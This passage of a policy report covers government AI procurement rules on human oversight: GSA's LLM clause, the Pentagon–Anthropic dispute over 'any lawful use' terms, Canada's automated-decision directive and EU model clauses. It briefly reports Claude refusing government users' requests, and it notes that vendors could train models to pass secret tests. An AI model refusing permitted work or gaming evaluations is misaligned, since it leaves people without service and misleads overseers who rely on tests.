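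In the disability example, the integrator sends medical records to the lab's model, so the lab handles government data and the duties flow down to it. If the integrator instead downloads a model and runs it on its own servers, the developer never receives a claimant's records, and the integrator has nobody to pass the duties to. The integrator must then provide the summaries, documentation and test access itself, even though it didn't build the model and may not fully understand it.

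The integrator remains responsible for complying with the clause in either case. It must make its best efforts to vet subcontractors, keep evidence such as their written assurances, and report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours. An agency can only find out whether the lab's logs are complete by asking for them and checking, because these steps don't show it.

### When the vendor changes the model

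An agency might test its raters and find that they catch 60 percent of the software's mistakes. If the vendor then replaces the model, the new one may make different mistakes, and the old result is no longer much use to the agency.

Under the final clause, a vendor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. GSA kept these periods from the March draft. Thirty days is probably enough for an agency that has prepared. Checking 240 old claims with known answers takes 120 hours at half an hour per claim, or one working day for 20 raters. An agency that starts collecting test claims only when the notice arrives will struggle to finish the test in time.

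The protection is weaker when an outside lab decides to retire the model. The integrator then has to pass on the lab's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available. Zava gives the example of a Claude model that Anthropic scheduled for retirement on November 30, 2026, with 61 days' notice. An agency told on the last permitted day would still have had 54 days, but the clause doesn't guarantee that another lab will give as much notice as Anthropic did.

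Vendors must also report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes outputs less truthful. They have seven calendar days after identifying the change to report it, so the agency may have used the worse model for some time before it finds out. In the disability example, at 1,200 claims a day, a week's delay could affect several thousand people.

### Testing and suspending the product

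The government may run automated tests of the product as the vendor has deployed and configured it for government users. These tests are more useful than a demonstration because a vendor's filters, instructions and document searches can change how a model behaves. GSA's March draft required vendors to provide the tools for such tests, but the final clause requires only their best efforts to do so. The draft also let the government keep its test questions secret, which makes it harder for a vendor to train a model to pass the tests.

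The tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors the government chooses. These automated tests measure the software, so they can't show whether a tired rater will notice a wrong score. None of the reported provisions requires a vendor to support planted errors or to hide a score until the rater has recorded a view. An agency that wants those features has to add them to its order.

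The documentation terms in the March draft were more closely linked to M-25-21. They required a vendor to supply, on request, information that an agency needed for its impact assessment, including how the system makes decisions. In June, GSA added an exception for trade secrets. Vendors have good reasons to protect their designs, but the exception may leave agencies with less help in explaining why a system produced a particular result, which is what matters most to a claimant.

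GSA strengthened the government's power to suspend an AI system. Under the first two drafts, the government could suspend a system "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which suggested that suspension required a performance problem. The final text reads, "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." An agency that discovers its raters are missing most mistakes could therefore stop using the product right away, without first proving that the vendor was at fault.

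Ending the contract altogether is more expensive. Trump's order on political bias called for vendors to pay for removing a system if an agency ended the contract because the vendor broke the principles and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time. GSA's March draft kept the payment but gave vendors no time to fix the problem. The June draft added written notice, a chance to fix the problem and a cap on what the vendor would owe. Under the final cap, a vendor with a $2 million order would owe at most $500,000, and the agency would pay anything above that. That may make an agency hesitate to remove a product its staff depend on.

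### Who objected, and what GSA changed

The loudest objections had little to do with human oversight. Vendors worried most about foreign components, control of data and the political neutrality rules.

In March, GSA banned any AI component that a foreign firm had made, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the government, called this "overly broad", noting that even American AI companies use overseas developers, international data and open-source components from around the world. The objection was persuasive, because hardly any modern AI product would have qualified under a literal reading of the ban.

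GSA relaxed the ban in June, but Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected that the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause exempts open-source components and "fully open" models from the duty to pass on the foreign-control terms. A model counts as fully open only if its developer publishes its design, weights, code and data, so models with only published weights aren't exempt.

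BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to limit the June draft to LLM developers and to exempt more commercial products. It argued that companies offering a standard service built on an LLM probably could not comply. GSA agreed only in part, exempting contractors' internal tools but expressly including document and productivity software with LLM features. Including that software was good for human control, because a summary in an ordinary office program can influence a benefit decision as much as one from a specialized product.

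Civil liberties groups and some vendors both disliked the "unbiased AI principles". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology raised concerns about them in a joint letter. GSA then removed most of the language, including the ban on building partisan or ideological judgments into a model. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

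Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, was still uneasy about tests for "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could apply that phrase to views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text left officials less opportunity to pressure vendors, though they could still try. An agency's right to suspend at any time makes this concern more serious, because the agency doesn't have to say whether it is protecting claimants from bad software or punishing a vendor whose model gives politically unwelcome answers.

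GSA also adopted much of Tillipman's proposal on data. The clause now protects records that exist because the government used the AI and that reveal how the government works, either individually or together. A log of the questions that raters ask about disability claims could qualify. The clause keeps a vendor from treating such logs as its own, but it may make it harder for the vendor to learn from the raters' corrections.

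Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, saw "many improvements" in the final text but said that parts could still discourage companies from selling to the government. GSA plans to take public comments again when it turns the deviation into a formal rule, but it has not said when that will be.

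## Can a government use its contracts to remove limits on what AI is allowed to do?

In fall 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told the AI company Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic kept two of the restrictions. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the department later barred Anthropic from its supply chain. Two courts have disagreed about whether these measures were legal, but neither has questioned the department's right to buy AI from companies that accept its terms.

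### The two uses Anthropic refused

The fullest public record is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department had a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could select and attack a target without a person deciding to strike.

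At first, the department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, they began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted a contract term that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

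On January 9, 2026, while the talks continued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every department contract for AI services. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to include "any lawful use" language in these contracts. Like OMB's memoranda, the memorandum needed no vote in Congress.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two limits. Claude Gov had a monitor that recorded risk scores, but the monitor couldn't block anything. Anthropic could see neither the scores nor the department's requests, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken the rules. Once the department had installed a model, Anthropic couldn't change it or switch it off. Claude's training could still lead it to decline some requests, which later mattered in court.

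### Who should decide how the military uses AI

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Three days later he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives."

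The government has a serious argument for removing such limits. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody outside a company can replace its executives for choosing the wrong limits for the military. Commanders also need to know before an operation what their software will do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said in a court declaration that the company had offered exceptions only if the department called in real time to ask for them. Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company is free to criticize the government and decline its business. But he says a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves the people who depend on its product uncertain.

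The Pentagon has also said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the department was fighting over who gets to decide, and keeping the limits would have restricted it little in the near term.

Amodei agreed in a public statement that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. Anthropic argued for keeping the limits on the grounds that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, agencies can lawfully buy some location records from data brokers, and AI could turn millions of such records into profiles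 of individual people.

The first part is easier to defend. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails, and the department could test the claim for itself. The second part asks a supplier to fill a gap that Congress left, which is an odd role for a company with products to sell. But under "any lawful use", the executive branch fills that gap until Congress acts. It decides how far to go and usually makes the first judgment about what is lawful, sometimes in classified programs that courts rarely see.

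### From a contract dispute to a ban

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with any agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats implied contradictory views of the company.

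Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump announced on social media that every agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that needed time, like the Defense Department, had up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Defense Department's formal letter arrived the same day.

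Agencies that had no part in the dispute complied within days. GSA removed Claude from USAi, its AI service for agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, and Veterans Affairs suspended access. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic how the measures would affect them.

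The government had taken several separate measures, and their legal position now differs:

| Measure | What it required | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's January 9 memorandum | "Any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts | Outside both lawsuits |
| Trump's February 27 order | All agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
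| Hegseth's February 27 order | Military contractors must end all business with Anthropic | Lin held it unlawful |
| Designation under a 2010 defense law | No Anthropic products in the department's national security systems | Lin held it unlawful |
| Exclusion under a 2018 supply chain law | No Claude in the department's supply chain | An appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

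### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the department had relied on two laws, and Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, noted that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement but chose the rarely used 2018 law instead.

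The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk more broadly than the 2010 law does. Under the 2010 law, it is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Under the 2018 law, it is the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or manipulate how it works.

In California, Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the narrower definition. The department's justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. After the company showed that it had no such access, the government stopped relying on that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future model. Lin replied that the department tests each new model before using it. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing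 it in public. Michael had written that the risk grew partly because the company was acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Four weeks later, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. He added that a recent dispute over an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions about AI regulation.

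Lin had given a much less alarming account of what appear to be some of the same incidents. According to Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention got refusals because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in the overseas operation, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

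The D.C. Circuit's reading matters for human control beyond this company, because if openly declared restrictions can make a product a supply chain risk, so could a safeguard that keeps a model from acting until a person approves. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the government's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words suggest that it had different threats in mind. The majority's worry was still reasonable, since nobody can fully predict how a large model will behave, and a military that discovers a refusal during an operation may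 have no time to find a substitute. But this applies to every vendor's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

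For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's access to most civilian agencies. Some contractors may go further than the law requires. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

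### What the military's own rules require

OMB's minimum practices don't cover national security systems, so the Defense Department's own policies set most of the rules for human control over its weapons. The main one is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

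That phrase doesn't require a person to approve each strike. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a drone that then finds and attacks vehicles by itself. The directive also requires realistic testing and two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before the military fields the weapon. Some weapons are exempt from the reviews, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

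Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive but much narrower. Suppose the department wanted Claude to choose targets for the drone. The directive would allow this once the weapon had passed its tests and reviews, while Anthropic's terms would forbid it even with every approval. But those terms covered only Claude, so the department could put another company's model in the same drone. The directive applies whichever vendor the department uses. It doesn't address surveillance, though, so it could not replace Anthropic's other limit.

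The directive and Anthropic's contract limit also differ in who can change and enforce them. The department can rewrite the directive on its own, though Congress has required it to report changes. Military officials enforce the directive through the chain of command, with access to the weapon, the test results and the people who use it. Anthropic could have gone to court over a breach of its terms or refused to renew, but it could not see what the department was doing, so in practice its limit depended on the department's willingness to keep its promise.

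The department could have accepted both the directive and the vendor's limit. Hegseth objected to the vendor's limit because the department can't remove it alone, but that also makes it useful to anyone who worries that a future secretary might weaken the directive.

### What other AI companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of the ban and later published part of the text. The agreement allows the department to use OpenAI's AI for all lawful purposes, but the AI may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The text cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI announced an added term prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

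On weapons, this term is weaker than Anthropic's limit. It forbids only what another rule already forbids, so it would allow an autonomous weapon that had passed the department's reviews. It still adds some protection, because a department policy is not a law, and a plain "any lawful use" term might not stop officials from ignoring one. With the policy written into the contract, OpenAI has grounds to object if they do. OpenAI also says the contract fixes these policies as they stood when it signed, so a later, weaker directive would not loosen the terms. That would be valuable protection, but the company has not published the whole contract, and no court has tested its interpretation.

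OpenAI relies on technical controls as well. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and with security-cleared staff involved. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was judging a competitor that had just replaced his company, so his view deserves some caution. OpenAI's arrangement may give it a better view of how the military uses its models than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

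Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work before the deadline, according to news reports in February. Companies have published too little of their defense contracts for outsiders to compare them properly. But the department had enough alternatives to move at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models by mid-June, according to a department statement that Fortune (2026) reported.

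The two limits on Claude therefore stayed in place, but the government removed Claude from the department and bought other models on terms it preferred. A customer can do that whenever a competitor will sell without the limit, so one vendor's refusal protects the public only if its rivals also refuse or its product is clearly better.

### The limits of governing by contract

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who criticized GSA's rules on political bias, thinks that contracts are a poor way to make policy on military AI. They bind only the parties, who can negotiate and change them without public debate. How much they restrain the government depends on the vendor's bargaining power and its ability to detect and challenge a breach. Her criticism applies to both sides of this dispute, because both wanted to use contracts to settle how far the government could go in watching its own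 citizens. Anthropic wanted a private agreement to limit that surveillance, and Hegseth wanted a standard clause to remove such limits.

The measures against Anthropic also go beyond what a dissatisfied customer normally does. An analysis in Just Security argues that a government-wide ban, combined with pressure on other companies to avoid the vendor, is a legal sanction rather than a judgment about operations. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. That caution would hurt human oversight, because the vendor is often the first to learn that a model is unreliable at some task, and officials need to hear about it.

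The dispute shows that purchasing rules can either support or weaken human control. In March 2024, OMB used a memorandum to make civilian agencies set limits on what AI could do without a person. In January 2026, Hegseth used one to remove vendors' limits from military contracts, and GSA's March draft would have overridden vendors' policies for civilian agencies too. None of these steps needed a new law, so an official can add or remove limits and a successor can reverse the choice.

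However, it is easier for an agency to remove a vendor's limit than to require human oversight. An agency that requires oversight has to find reviewers, give them time and check whether they catch mistakes. To remove a limit, it only has to get the vendor to agree or find another vendor. The legal risk is also fairly low if the government goes no further, because an "any lawful use" term concerns only the product it is buying. Hegseth ran into legal trouble in California when he tried to control whom contractors dealt with in their other business.

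Congress could settle the question in a way no contract can. A statute requiring a human decision before AI used lethal force would bind the department whichever model it bought, and "any lawful use" would then cover only uses that met that requirement.

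## What do other governments require when they buy or use AI?

For its most serious automated decisions, Canada's federal government requires a person to make the final decision. Neither of OMB's main memoranda on AI use requires this. Starting in December 2027, a European Union law will require sellers of high-risk AI to design their products for human oversight. Until then, European public bodies can choose to put nearly the same wording into their contracts. Britain and Australia rely heavily on guidance and optional clauses, and American cities have begun to share forms and contract terms.

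### What Canada's directive covers

The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees the Canadian government's operations, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019. Like an OMB memorandum, the directive instructs departments and didn't need a vote in the legislature.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers far more software than M-25-21's minimum practices do. It applies to any system that makes "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, scores, recommendations and summaries count if an official sees them while making a decision, even when the official makes the final decision.

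In the United States, a rater's independent review can take disability software out of the high-impact category, but Canada's rules would still cover the software. They would also cover an AI agent that gathers hospital records for the rater, since the guide lists software that presents information from multiple sources to an officer. A small pilot would be covered too if it affected real claimants.

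The directive covers not only AI but also programs that follow rules written by people, if they replace or assist an official's judgment. A program falls outside the directive if it only does arithmetic or applies a clear legal test, such as a minimum age of 18.

The exclusions mostly depend on who uses the system. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of the statute that created it, and the Canadian Armed Forces are outside the legal definition of a department. National security systems are also exempt, although the guide asks departments to follow every requirement that wouldn't harm security. Systems that predate April 2020 are covered only once a department significantly modifies them.

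### How a questionnaire decides whether a person must decide

Before it launches a covered system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is an online questionnaire. The current version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures that reduce risk, worth up to 77, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The department's risk points, as a percentage of 169, place the system at one of four levels. The 2023 text of the directive attached these duties to them:

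| Level | Score | Likely effects of the decision | What a person must do | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | Nothing in each case | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible | Nothing in each case | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | Take part at specific points and make the final decision | The department's most senior official |
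| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | Take part at specific points and make the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The approval requirements in the table differ sharply from current US practice, in which officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk. A Canadian department needs approval from a committee of ministers to automate a Level IV decision.

An official must make every final decision if a system is rated Level III, but the software can decide alone at Level II. The scoring makes it easier than it looks to move a system from Level III to Level II. If a department earns at least 80 percent of the points for reducing risk, it may deduct 15 percent from its risk score. Suppose the disability system scores 90 out of 169, or 53 percent, which puts it in Level III. If the department also earns 62 of the 77 points for measures such as consultation, data checks and audit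 trails, its score falls to 76.5, or 45 percent, and the system appears to drop to Level II. The same deduction would lower the level of any system with a risk score between roughly 51 and 59 percent.

Rewarding good precautions has some merit, but an audit trail doesn't make a wrongly refused disability claim any less serious for the claimant, and the department would be giving up the safeguard of a human decision in return.

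The questionnaire also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is strict for questions about precautions but lenient for questions about risk. A department that buys a product from a secretive vendor may not know much about the algorithm or its data, and questions about data carry 55 of the 169 risk points, slightly more than the 52 for the system's impact on people. A buyer that learned less about its product could therefore end up with a lower level and fewer duties.

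The government tells departments to bring in lawyers, privacy staff and other specialists, and to repeat the assessment before launch, which should catch some of these problems. Qualified experts must also review systems at Level II and above, and the department must publish the review or a summary.

### What the human decision involves

A person who must make the final decision could still approve whatever the software recommends. A department with a Level III system could give its officials six minutes per file and still comply. If they reviewed no better than Anthropic's testers did, they would approve most of the wrong scores.

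The 2023 text did little about this. It required training at the higher levels and "specific human intervention points", but it set no minimum time per file and no test of whether officials notice mistakes. It did give claimants more notice and explanation than M-25-21 does. From Level II up, departments had to tell people in advance that an automated system would make or help make the decision. At the higher levels, they also had to explain refusals in plain language.

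The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft from November 2024, proposed a stronger human role. At Levels III and IV, people would have to review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. At the lower levels, they would take part in quality assurance and could also override decisions. Departments would have to record human overrides, complaints and unexpected effects, and use them to find and correct problems. Departments could also use these records to start checking whether reviewers are careful, though the records alone can't show this.

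The government adopted the latest revision on June 24, 2025, after its fourth review of the directive. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the revision made systems more transparent, strengthened the accountability of senior officials, and improved testing and monitoring. That summary doesn't mention any change to the requirement that a human make the final decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026), a legal paper, still describes this requirement as mandatory at the top two levels, although it cites the 2023 version. The rule is probably still in the directive, perhaps with wording close to the draft. Systems already in use had until June 24, 2026, to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting a US risk framework to Canadian rules.

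### What Canada asks of vendors

The directive binds departments and sets out what they must obtain from vendors. Under the 2023 text, a department that licensed proprietary software had to receive and keep every released version. The government also had to retain the right to access and test the system for an audit, investigation or court case, and the right to let outsiders review it. The 2024 draft kept these rights.

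These requirements would have helped the courts in the COMPAS case find out how the software worked. Keeping old versions of the software is useful for a similar reason. If a claimant challenges a refusal two years later, the department can run the version that scored the claim, even if the vendor has since replaced it.

Exceptions are harder to get in Canada than in the United States, where an agency's own chief AI officer grants waivers. A Canadian department has to apply to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board after its chief information officer and the senior official in charge of the project sign the request.

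### Do Canadian departments comply?

According to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, the *Globe and Mail* reported soon after the launch that departments had submitted only one impact assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. The Treasury Board replied that more would follow.

More assessments followed, largely from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the immigration department. It had published seven by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question in IRCC's *CIMM* (2023). The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reported that nearly half of all published assessments concerned that department's systems. Immigration officials make a very large number of decisions about individuals, but it seems unlikely that one department ran almost half of the government's automated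 decision systems, so other departments were probably late or had decided that the directive didn't apply to them.

In November 2025, the government published its first AI Register. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analyzed all 409 systems on it, from 42 institutions. About 39 percent were in use and 44 percent were still in development. Most were internal tools, and many, such as office chatbots, wouldn't need an impact assessment. Dividing the number of published assessments by the number of registered systems therefore wouldn't give a valid compliance rate.

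The register contains little information about whether officials control the decisions. Das and colleagues found that entries emphasized technical features and efficiency and rarely explained how staff were trained, how they should recognize a failure, or how much discretion they had. One system at the employment department, for example, predicts which unemployment insurance cases would have the same result if officials recalculated them. If a prediction is wrong and nobody reviews the case, somebody may keep receiving the wrong amount. About a quarter of entries didn't specify what data the system used.

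The register shows only what departments disclose, and their human review could be better than it suggests. Officials assembled the register from existing documents. The government calls it an early version with basic features and has promised an improved one. Canada's rule on human decisions is much stricter than the United States' rule, but for now outsiders can't see whether anyone follows either one.

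Under the 2023 text, if a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can use any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows. Officials left that section out of the 2024 draft, which instead had the government's chief information officer monitor departments and recommend improvements.

### From Amsterdam's terms to the European model clauses

European purchasing conditions for AI began in Amsterdam, which started developing standard terms for buying algorithmic systems around 2018. The city's lawyers distinguished the technical information an auditor would need, such as code and data, from an account of the choices behind the system and an explanation that a resident could use to contest a decision. Vendors could then protect trade secrets and still provide some explanation.

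A group of public buyers hosted by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, developed model contract clauses for AI from Amsterdam's terms. It shared a first set in April 2023 and a revised set that September, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The European Commission's *EU model contractual AI clauses pilot procurements AI* invited public bodies to use the clauses voluntarily and adapt them to each purchase. The current version, aligned with the AI Act as adopted in 2024, came out on March 5, 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The update includes a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for all other AI and a commentary on how to use them, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*.

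The oversight clause is in the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). The supplier must design the system to be "effectively overseen by natural persons" for as long as the buyer uses it. Before delivery, the supplier must also take measures that enable the people in charge of oversight to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate:

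- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The clauses are much more specific about oversight than GSA's March 2026 draft. They also mention automation bias by name, although people who are aware of a bias may still fail to resist it.

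The clause covers the product, so a supplier could meet every requirement by selling a benefits office disability software with an excellent override button, even if the office then assigned one rater to 1,200 claims a day. In an optional annex, the buyer can list particular technical and organizational measures. A cautious office could use the annex to require features for testing its raters, such as planted errors.

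Other parts of the document support human control. The system must record events automatically. When the contract ends, the supplier must hand over the logs it controls. Real-time access to logs is optional. On request, the supplier must test the system in the buyer's environment, using measures and thresholds set in advance. If the supplier substantially modifies the system, it must reassess whether the system meets the terms.

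An optional article comes closest to addressing Amsterdam's original concern. It requires the supplier to help explain the AI's role in an individual decision and to provide the technical information needed to do so, which can include the source code and details of the training data. The buyer may then share this information with the person affected. GSA's June draft, by contrast, added an exception for trade secrets. Many suppliers would presumably resist the European article, and a small municipality may find it hard to insist on it.

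A supplier that has reason to think its system doesn't meet the clauses must correct it immediately and inform the buyer. The article on corrective action sets no penalty. The clauses are a schedule to a larger agreement, so a buyer that wants compensation or the right to end the contract needs to include those terms in that agreement.

### Who uses the European clauses

Nobody has to use the EU model contractual clauses. Their disclaimer describes them as a working document that "does not reflect an official position of the European Commission", and buyers are fully responsible for how they use them. There is little public evidence of how many authorities have signed contracts on these terms. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, an opinion piece, describes them as a source of good practice for private companies but does not count their users.

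In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticized the 2023 version. He expected most public purchases of AI to fall under the light version of the clauses, and worried that if suppliers could judge for themselves whether a use was high-risk, they and their customers would be tempted to choose the less demanding terms.

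His second worry still partly applies. Under the AI Act as adopted, a provider can conclude that a system in a listed field isn't high-risk because it only performs a narrow or preparatory task. This resembles the "principal basis" argument in the United States, but the EU left less room for it. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk, and software that scores claimants on their health would very likely count as profiling. The light clauses also cover human oversight, according to the OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026).

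### Article 14 and the delay

Most of the oversight clause comes from Article 14 of the AI Act, some of it word for word. Article 14 will impose the same design duty by law on providers of high-risk AI, whether they sell to a government or a private company. Systems that decide who gets public benefits are on the high-risk list.

The Act goes further than the model clauses in two ways. First, it requires the organization that uses the AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office that left one untrained rater in charge of everything would be at risk of breaking the law, even if its supplier had complied. Second, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, before anyone acts on it. Governments can lift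 this requirement for police, border and immigration work if they consider it disproportionate, and those areas include many of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them in its Digital Omnibus package. They would have started once technical standards and other compliance tools were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both chose fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the resulting amendments on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*. The high-risk rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028, to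 AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

Disability software is a stand-alone system, so its supplier has an extra 16 months before Article 14 applies. During that time, the model clauses are one of the few ways a public body can get the article's protections. An office that signs a contract with these clauses in January 2027 can hold its supplier to them about 11 months before the law applies.

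A contract may matter for even longer with older systems. A product on the market before the new date is generally exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. If such a system was meant for public authorities, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave its suppliers and users until August 2030 to comply. An office that bought its software early, without the clauses, could therefore have no enforceable right to a stop button for years.

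A public body that relies on a contract has to notice a breach and pursue the supplier itself, even though it may depend on that supplier to keep paying benefits. Once the AI Act's duties apply, national authorities will be able to investigate, and a provider that violates its duties will face fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined.

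### The United Kingdom and Australia

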